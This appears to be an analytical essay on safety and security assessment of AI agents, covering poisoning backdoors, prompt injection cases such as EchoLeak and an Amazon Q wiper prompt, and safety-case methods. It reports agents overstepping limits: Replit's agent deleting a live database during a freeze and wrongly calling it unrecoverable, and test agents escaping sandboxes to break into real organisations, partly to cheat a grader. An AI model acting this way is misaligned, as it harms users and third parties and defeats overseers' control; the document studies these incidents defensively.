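Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on poisoned data alone cannot get the same protection. The attacker marks some training examples as triggers according to a secret rule, and the model has to learn the rule from those marks. A defender with as many marked examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work.

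Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender must already have some examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an incident. The proof concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues. In their constructions, the attacker also uses other means, such as the random numbers or the parameters. A company that buys a finished model therefore faces a harder problem with a dishonest supplier than with poisoned web pages.

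### The model and the system around it

An error in a model becomes dangerous only through the system that uses it. Suppose a car's designers let it brake for an obstacle only after its classifier has detected one in each of ten consecutive pictures. If the classifier misreads 1% of pictures and its errors are independent, the probability that it misreads all ten is $10^{-20}$. But if an attacker paints a pattern on the road, the pattern appears in every picture, so the classifier may well misread all ten. Needless braking is already on the designers' list of hazards, but they may have dismissed it because they assumed that errors were independent.

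The effect of a prompt attack on a language model depends on what the model's output can do. A chatbot that turns hostile after five sentences insults its user, a hazard that any developer would list and that sometimes occurs without an attack. If the model can also delete files, as the architect's assistant could, that ability comes from the system, not the prompt.

The backdoor adds a hazard to the classifier, but for the bank as a whole it is only another cause of bad loans. Every lender lists approving people who cannot repay as a hazard, and a classifier without a backdoor makes that mistake too. In this respect, the backdoored classifier looks much like Triton in the refinery.

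The bank also faces a hazard that ordinary mistakes would not create, because an outsider can now decide who gets a loan. If 2% of approved borrowers normally fail to repay, the bank can set aside money for that. But the company with the key could sell approvals in one week to 5,000 people the bank would have refused. This is an added hazard even in a description of the whole bank, because it depends on a function that the company put into the classifier.

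The bank could limit the damage without knowing whether a backdoor exists. It might require a person to check applications whenever approvals rise sharply, or round the requested amounts to the nearest hundred before passing them to the classifier. Rounding would erase a signature hidden in the last digits, but a company that expected this could hide the signature in the applicant's address instead.

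## AI agents that delete, leak or break in

The bank could limit the damage from a hidden backdoor because its classifier could only approve or refuse loans. An AI agent can usually do more. It combines a language model with a program that turns the model's text into commands and runs them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this program an orchestrator. If the model writes that a file should be deleted, the orchestrator runs a delete command, which works only if the orchestrator's account has permission to delete that file.

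### Permissions and instructions

An agent's permissions therefore largely determine what harm it can do. Suppose the architect's assistant can read the project folder but not change it. A planted line, a misread checklist or an unlucky random choice could lead the model to write a delete command, but the computer would block it. If the assistant can also send email, it could leak the drawings but still couldn't delete them.

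Agents often have wider permissions than their tasks require. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. For example, an architect who lets an assistant tidy one subfolder may give it the power to delete the whole project. Permissions also matter less when an agent is good at breaking into computers, because it may obtain access nobody gave it.

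Prompt injection works because a language model receives its input as one stream of text, which combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any emails, files or web pages the agent has fetched. The model predicts what comes next from all of it, so an instruction in a fetched email can influence that prediction just as the user's request does. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it doesn't need an account on the system.

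Older software had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can largely prevent this by giving each field a fixed format, so that the database treats a customer's name only as a name. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no such format. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model still has to interpret the label correctly.

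### A deleted database and a planted instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrote that the data was unrecoverable, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually.

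In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. He called this "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The Stack was sceptical of parts of the story because Lemkin had not published the exact prompts and the "production" database belonged to a quickly built test project.

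The agent could delete the data because it worked directly on the database that the live app used. Lemkin's eleven warnings only added text to the model's input, which did not restrict its access. A database enforces permissions regardless of what the model writes. Replit began separating development data from live data that weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and can read only a copy of it.

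The agent can still cause live data to be deleted in one way, but the owner must now approve it. If the agent removes a table from the development database, Replit removes the same table from the live one when the owner publishes the next version. Replit first flags any change that could destroy data and waits for approval, but an owner who approves without reading could still lose the table.

In the same month, someone tried to cause this kind of loss on purpose through Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming responsibility said they had submitted a change to Amazon's public code on 13 July, then planted an instruction that went out in an official release on 17 July. The instruction was to delete files on the programmer's computer,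 along with stored data, servers and user accounts in Amazon's cloud, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

Excessive permissions also contributed to this attack. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that an overly broad access token let the attacker add code, which the release process then automatically included in a release. A syntax error kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything. Amazon replaced the token, removed the code, issued a new version and told customers to uninstall the old one.

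The Amazon case is partly a supply-chain attack because the planted text came inside the product, whereas the line in the contractor's proposal was in a document that the assistant read while working. But as in Replit's case, the hazard is that an agent with permission to delete live data is about to delete data its user wants to keep. Engineers can test for this by telling an agent to delete a dummy record from a live database and checking that the database blocks the deletion.

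Replit's accident destroyed data, at least for a while, but the deliberate attack on Amazon destroyed none. The attacker may not have wanted to destroy any, since the instruction was reportedly meant as a warning about Amazon's security, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*.

Amazon closed the route the planted instruction had used, but that would not stop the assistant from deleting something by mistake. Replit removed its agent's permission to change live data directly, which protects against both mistakes and planted instructions.

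Attacks still need some defences of their own because they can affect many users at once. Replit's agent harmed one customer's project, but programmers had installed Amazon's extension more than 964,000 times. If a working version of the instruction had run on 1% of those installations, about 9,600 programmers could have lost data within days. Releasing each update to a small group first would limit such an attack but would not have helped Lemkin.

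### Three permissions that are dangerous together

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a firm's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents, follow instructions hidden in the email, and send confidential material to the outsider.

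Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and the researchers published it in June under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and the public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists no exploitation.

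Five days after the publication, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Each ability is fairly harmless alone. A stranger cannot instruct an assistant that reads private files but never sees outside text, and an assistant that cannot send anything out cannot pass private data to an attacker.

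Whether the combination is a hazard as soon as someone switches the system on, before any attacker has noticed it, depends on the definition of "hazard". Willison writes that anyone who grants all three abilities has "a nasty security hole", which in safety terms is closer to a vulnerability than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would not list the combination as a hazard if the product's purpose requires it, and an assistant that answers questions about a person's email has to read both private and outside text. They would list the state it can lead to, in which confidential material reaches an outsider without an employee's approval. Ladkin's definition would probably include the combination itself, because it substantially raises risk.

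On either definition, analysts can find the problem from the design alone, but they have to look at the whole system because the danger comes from combining tools. If a company connects its agent to four tools that read private data, five that bring in outside text and three that can send messages, there are $4 \times 5 \times 3 = 60$ dangerous combinations of one tool from each group. A security team that reviews the tools one at a time might approve them all.

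Copilot is a harder case because Microsoft had tried to withhold the third ability. Copilot could not send emails on its own, and Microsoft had added a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter for outgoing links and a list of sites from which the page could load content. EchoLeak got past all of them. If these safeguards had ruled out a leak until then, the attack made that hazard possible.

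A classifier that judges whether an email contains planted instructions will miss some of them, so it can make leaks rarer but cannot rule them out. Leaks caused by planted emails were a known hazard well before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper on prompt injection, describes a similar leak from Copilot that Microsoft learned of in February 2024 and fixed that July. In that attack the employee had to click on a link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

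Later in 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offered designers a similar rule. As reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: (1) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (2) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (3) it can change things and communicate externally. The rule is meant to apply until developers can reliably make models detect and refuse prompt injection.

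Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so the rule also covers the architect's assistant, which reads outside documents and can delete private files. The rule would not have protected Lemkin's database if only Lemkin was giving the agent text, because the agent could access and change a sensitive system but processed no untrustworthy input. Meta's diagram of the rule labels this pair of properties "Safe". Meta wrote the rule to limit the harm from prompt injection, so a team that used it as a complete hazard analysis would miss deletions that no attacker caused.

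### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers to learn which safeguards each model needs. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during such tests.

OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks in which an agent has to exploit software and retrieve a secret string. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out, exchanged messages with agents working on other tasks, and began looking for solutions on outside services. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained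 full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the right string, but their messages and written reasoning show that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The lack of an acceptable way to give up probably contributed to the break-in.

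OpenAI had several chances to stop it. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not understand its significance. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, and blocked one of their routes to the internet. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were back online. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the agents' written reasoning during these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

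OpenAI (2026) adds, in its first disclosure and later updates, that the models used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI withdrew the main model involved from research use and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

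The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of a fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning in every run eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, and then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated.
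- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

### Whose intent counts

Hugging Face had to find the compromised servers, shut the intruder out and determine what it had taken, whether or not a person had intended the break-in. The break-in was an attack under CISA's definition, which includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access.

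The developers classify the events differently. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and Malwarebytes' *OpenAI’s agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face agreed that no person had deliberately started an attack. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. In *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the OECD's automated incident monitor also classifies Anthropic's incidents as a malfunction.

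If only the developer's intent counts, both cases are failures, because neither company wanted its models to enter those systems. But both companies had given their models the task of breaking into computers and had switched off safeguards that would normally get in the way, so the failure was in which systems the models attacked.

One could instead look for intent in the agents. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to join in. In most of Anthropic's runs, the models' reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents resemble attackers more than Anthropic's do, although the four runs of Opus 4.7 come close. The evidence is weak because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour, and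 people disagree about whether a model can have intentions.

Engineers can estimate the danger without settling that dispute. Methods for ordinary failures assume that a part does not look for a way around its safeguard. OpenAI's agents did, combining several previously unknown flaws and sharing what worked, and they found another way out within days of the repair. Developers estimating the likelihood of an incident should therefore treat a capable agent under test as an attacker, even if they would classify the incident itself as a failure.

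### Whether the hazard belonged on the list

The developers should have listed the hazard of an agent under test acting on a system outside the test. They were running the tests to measure their models' ability to break into computers, so the dangerous function was there from the start. It would be more excusable for a refinery's engineers to omit "our safety controller breaks into another company", because the controller has that function only if an intruder adds it.

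Both companies must have recognised this hazard in some form, since they meant to keep the test machines off the internet, but they wrongly treated it as ruled out. In Anthropic's case the connection had been open all along, so someone could have discovered it before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem.

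That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its isolated environment and had not knowingly given the agents a connection. The agents got out through flaws that nobody there knew about. Those flaws made the hazard reachable from the beginning too, but only for an agent skilled enough to find them. An environment that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for a more skilled successor, even if nothing else changes.

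This gives developers a practical reason to list the hazard even when they believe they have excluded it. A team that expects its isolation to fail at some point will also monitor the agents, decide who can stop a test, and treat the first unauthorised connection as an emergency. OpenAI has since adopted such measures. It now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

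### The European Commission's response

The European Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about how they controlled the risk. The office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

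Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied when the requests became public. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, whether the companies should have foreseen the hazard and guarded against it will matter much more than whether the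 break-ins are called attacks.

### Comparing accidents with injections

In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorised access to a real organisation without any attacker prompting it. The rate is imprecise because four of the six runs involved the same test and the same company. It also depends on how many test environments had an open connection. The models had been told to break into something, so the rate is of little use for estimating the risk from an assistant that summarises proposals.

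After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A rate measured without these safeguards therefore cannot be compared directly with one measured in a finished product.

The success rate of prompt injection measures something else again, namely how often an agent obeys a planted instruction once it has read one. To compare it with the rate of accidents, a company also needs to know how often its agent meets such instructions. Let $u$ be the chance that a task goes wrong without an attacker, $a$ the share of tasks that contain a planted instruction, and $q$ the chance that the agent follows it. Attacks and accidents then cause equally many harmful actions when

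$$a = \frac{u}{q}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has Anthropic's accident rate of one in 23,500 and follows 1% of planted instructions. Successful attacks would outnumber accidents once more than one task in 235 contained a planted instruction. An agent that works only on a company's own files might never reach that level, but one that reads email from strangers could pass it in an afternoon if an attacker sent enough messages.

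## What the distinction changes in the assessment of AI systems

A hospital that wants to use an AI agent may have to convince a regulator or its own managers that the agent is safe enough. It can do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital would usually list the hazards and argue that each is rare or mild enough, using failure rates, test results and a description of the safeguards.

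Suppose a safety case covers only accidents. If an attack makes a listed hazard more likely, the list of hazards can stay the same, but the case needs new failure rates, a new check of whether the safeguards fail independently, and repeat tests that include attackers. If an attack creates a new hazard, the list itself needs revision, because nothing in the case deals with that hazard.

### What survives in an existing safety case

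*Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) works through an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's body. The case starts from the claim that the pump works properly in use. That claim is supported by claims that the staff know how to use the pump, that it is configured correctly, that it will keep working, and that the pump the hospital bought is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested.

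Most of these claims keep their wording when the assessment considers attackers, but they need more support. Training has to cover security, and a second person may have to check the configuration. The claim that the two pumps are equivalent becomes much harder to defend, since someone in the supply chain could alter a pump without changing how it looks. The evidence can also be attacked, because someone who compromises an analysis tool could make it leave out some of its findings.

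Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud write that the hazards remain the same but that judgements about their likelihood might change. However, they add two claims near the top of the revised case, that the pump keeps information confidential and that it does not help anyone attack it or other systems, and they call the leaks "new hazards". These positions are consistent if the first applies only to the patient's injury. Leaks are added because the hospital now counts disclosure as a loss, and attacks on other systems are added because an intruder could give the pump a function it never had.

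In a later article, Netkachova and Bloomfield list the areas of a case that need more scrutiny. Several concern the support for existing claims. Safeguards may no longer be independent, threats change after the device goes into use, and security controls weaken as attackers improve. A hospital that planned to keep a pump for 15 years might have to replace it after eight because nobody can still defend its software. Two other areas, the supply chain and the use of the device in attacks, can also require revisiting the list of hazards.

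### Revising a case line by line

*Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, describes how to revise a finished safety case, using a takeaway coffee cup as an example. They start at the top of the case and mark every assumption, claim and piece of evidence that a malicious person could make false, then do the same at each level below.

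One assumption at the top of the case is that the cup contains no toxic material, so the case can focus on burns. That assumption no longer holds if someone might poison the cups. Further down, the case relies on safe storage, with instructions on the packaging and a weekly check. Bandur and colleagues add restricted access, tamper protection and vetting of the people who can enter the store.

They first put these additions in separate security branches, but found that this duplicated parts of the argument and made it harder to see how safety and security affect each other, so they rewrote the claims to cover both. In the new version, two people check the packages each week for damage and tampering, and sign a record that nobody can alter.

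This method is good at finding hazards that an assumption had excluded, but it is less likely to find one that the case never mentions. Suppose someone prints a fake payment code on the cups, and customers who scan it lose money. The cups are still strong, clean and well insulated, so every claim about burns and poison remains true. Bandur and colleagues partly cover this gap by having an independent team look for more hazards. They say the method is not a full security analysis, and they have yet to compare it with a method that treats safety and security as equals.

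### When the use is unknown

Engineers can list the ways a cup or a pump might hurt someone because they know what it is for. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that a specific purpose also lets engineers quantify the hazards and determine how dependable the system must be. A general-purpose language model has no specific purpose, since one company may use it to plan holidays and another to draft prescriptions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to focus on the deployed system and its use instead of the model alone.

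As a remedy, Khlaaf borrows the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions a system is designed to work in, since a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI systems, Khlaaf groups these conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. Analysts go through the combinations and record the hazards in each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin because its training images did not properly represent all groups of patients.

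Khlaaf requires a separate assessment for each application, which makes the task manageable. Estimating the likelihood of each hazard remains an open problem.

Attackers have no reason to stay within the conditions described in a safety case. Suppose a hospital approves an AI assistant only for typed letters from doctors the hospital knows. The measured accident rate applies only to such letters, but an attacker can send something else. The hospital needs software that rejects other documents, because stating the restriction in the safety case does not enforce it.

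*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that researchers and developers have proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The argument in these cases is mostly that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its risks throughout its design, and that testing is only one step. They want evidence from a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement.

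This criticism is stronger when a system may be attacked, because release tests can miss a backdoor planted during training. Records of where the training data came from may then be more useful than another round of tests.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Some proposals consider only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear whether a model with a badly specified goal counts as a hazard before it could do that much harm. Their sample argument covers two hazardous events: a model with capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They support each part with evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment. The sample is useful for organising evidence about hazards that have already been identified, but gives little help in finding others.

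Ghosh and colleagues trace weaknesses in an agent's components to the harm that the whole system could cause. For example, prompt injection can lead to a dangerous action, and a poisoned memory to decisions based on a false history. They add that a model's harmless behaviour can become harmful once the model is part of a larger system. An agent told to plan an efficient day might cancel a doctor's appointment, even though a plan with fewer appointments would seem harmless in a test of the model alone. Analysts who start from known weaknesses will find causes more easily than new hazards, so they still need to ask what the agent could do with each of its tools.

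### A hospital assistant

An invented example shows how an assessment could combine these methods. A hospital's AI assistant reads patients' records and letters from outside doctors, copies facts such as a patient's weight into the record, and drafts medication orders. A doctor signs each order, and pharmacy software then checks the dose against the recorded weight. The hospital wants to prevent three losses: injury to a patient, disclosure of a patient's records, and medicines reaching people who misuse them.

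The analysts first list the hazards without their causes, as in STPA-Sec, and then fill in the first three rows of the table by looking for accidental and deliberate causes of each hazard. They fill in the fourth row by asking which dangerous states the design is supposed to exclude, and the fifth by asking what each component could do if someone changed its code, instructions or training.

| Hazard | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Evidence needed |
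|---|---|---|---|
| A signed order specifies a dangerous dose | A nurse types a weight of 90 kg instead of 9 kg | A letter tells the assistant to record 90 kg | Error rate on ordinary orders; tests with planted letters; proof that the checks use separate data |
| A patient needs a medicine and has no order for it | The assistant overlooks one item in a long list | Someone floods the assistant with requests | Rate of omissions; a timed drill in which staff write orders by hand |
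| A patient's record is open to someone with no right to see it | The assistant attaches the wrong patient's notes | A planted instruction sends notes to an outside address | Rate of mix-ups; tests that the network blocks unapproved addresses |
| The pharmacy accepts an unsigned order (excluded by design) | An update removes the signature check | An intruder uses the assistant's account to submit orders | Attempts to submit unsigned orders from that account, repeated after every update |
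| An outsider can choose what the assistant prescribes (added) | Unlikely, as the model would have to learn a usable trigger by chance | Someone plants a backdoor during training | Records of the model's training; tests of a rule that blocks suspicious orders whatever the model drafts |

For the first row, suppose the assistant drafts 200,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 has a dangerous dose. The doctor misses one in 20 of these, and the pharmacy software one in 50. If the two checks fail independently, the hospital can expect

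$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.2$$

dangerous orders a year, or one every five years.

One of the analysts then considers a letter that tells the assistant to record 90 kg for a child who weighs 9 kg. The assistant drafts an order for ten times the right dose, and the pharmacy software approves it because it uses the same false weight, so only the doctor can stop the order. If 100 such letters arrive and the assistant obeys ten of them, an average of 0.5 dangerous orders get past the doctor, as many as the hospital expected from accidents in two and a half years.

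This attack adds no hazard, but it exposes a mistake in the estimate for accidents. A nurse who types 90 instead of 9 defeats the software in the same way. If that happens in one order in 10,000, it leads to 20 dangerous drafts a year, and the doctor misses one of them. The hospital should have expected about 1.2 dangerous orders a year from accidents, six times its first estimate. Taking the weight for the pharmacy check directly from the ward's electronic scales would help against both the letter and the typing error.

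The fifth row needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a certain phrase in a letter makes the model draft an order for strong painkillers. Anyone who knows the phrase could get the drugs to sell, perhaps without injuring the patient named on the order. The error rate on ordinary orders would not reveal this weakness. The hospital could require a doctor to enter a diagnosis personally before the pharmacy releases such a drug. Engineers can test this rule with made-up orders, without finding the phrase.

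### What red-team results show about accidents

The hospital might also ask specialists to attack the assistant before it goes into use, which AI developers call *red teaming*. Khlaaf points out that a red team in cybersecurity stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers usually use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. In both cases the testers choose inputs to cause trouble, so their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

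Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's AI research assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. They used 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs. They scored the results from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success) at three stages of the assistant's work. For attacks hidden in retrieved material, the average score fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the final report. For harmful requests that came directly from the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

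The testers inserted the hidden attacks as if the assistant had already retrieved them, because writing a document that a search will reliably find takes a long time. This makes it easier to tell which component stops an attack, but the results don't account for the chance that the assistant would never retrieve the document. If an attack works in 20% of such tests and the assistant would retrieve the document in 1 in 50 tasks, the attack would succeed in 1 in 250 tasks.

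Ghosh and colleagues say they studied deliberate misuse, not accidental failures such as those that arise when a user's goal is ambiguous. To measure the rate of accidents, the hospital would have to run its assistant on a representative sample of real orders. By the rule of thumb for clean records, 30,000 orders without a dangerous dose would suggest a rate below one in 10,000. If the sample contained no planted letters, that result would not apply to them.

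Some red-team results are still useful for estimating the risk of accidents. A successful attack proves that the system can reach a hazardous state, though not that an accident could lead to it. Testers can also count how often the doctor and the pharmacy software catch a dangerous draft, which matters whatever caused the draft. An attacker would probably choose doses that look plausible, so doctors may catch a larger share of accidental errors than of planted ones. The doctors' catch rate in red-team tests would then be a cautious estimate of their catch rate for accidental errors.

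### One analysis or two

The hospital could give the whole assessment to one team or have safety and security specialists work separately. Netkachova and Bloomfield favour integration, partly because customers do not want to pay twice for assurance or discover late in a project that safety and security requirements conflict.

*Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes such a conflict on a ship. Anyone on board could use a control that made the engines more efficient for a while but less reliable in the long run. Security engineers wanted to require a password and lock people out after repeated mistakes. Safety engineers objected that the crew might need the control in an emergency, when a lockout could endanger their lives. The two groups agreed to put a lock on the door of the control's room instead, although this meant that nobody could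 find out afterwards who had used the control. A hospital that made doctors log in again before each urgent order could face the same problem.

Asplund and colleagues estimate that early contact between the two groups could save 20% of costs. In one project, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those interacted unexpectedly with safety. Late changes to software can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work, and

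$$0.16 \times 0.05 \times 25 = 0.2.$$

This is closer to an upper limit than a typical saving, because it assumes that every conflict would otherwise be found late and cost the maximum to fix. If late changes cost five times the original work on average, the saving would be 4%.

Merging the two analyses also has drawbacks. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, report that engineers have not widely adopted any unified method. Joint workshops take a lot of time, and security teams are often too small to attend them all. Safety engineers who try to judge security on their own may become overconfident. Several major security patches can also arrive before engineers finish repeating a joint analysis.

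Johnson and Kelly recommend that the two groups work separately but exchange specific information at agreed points. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has taken a similar approach. According to StarFish Medical, the agency's draft guidance on cybersecurity recommended separate safety and security risk assessments, with a check that measures to reduce one kind of risk do not create risks of the other kind.

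The hospital's safety and security groups could sensibly share one list of losses and hazards, with each group looking for causes using its own methods. They would meet whenever either group proposed a new safeguard or found a hazard missing from the list. They would also need to meet about any safeguard they both rely on, because the safety group might count on a pharmacy check that the security group knows how to defeat.

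Assessors also have to decide how often to repeat their work. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) explains that engineers expect a safety case to stay valid until there is a major change to the system or its use, whereas a security argument has to keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. This difference is smaller for AI agents. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an update to the model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is finished, so the safety group may have to repeat its work nearly as often as the security group.

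Not every change requires repeating the whole assessment. If someone publishes a better way to hide instructions in letters, the hospital needs to revise its estimates and test its safeguards again, but it can probably keep its list of hazards. A new model requires new tests on ordinary orders as well as on letters with hidden instructions, including tests of behaviour that the update was not meant to change. If the hospital lets the assistant send messages to patients, both groups have to review the list of hazards again, even if nobody has discovered a new attack.
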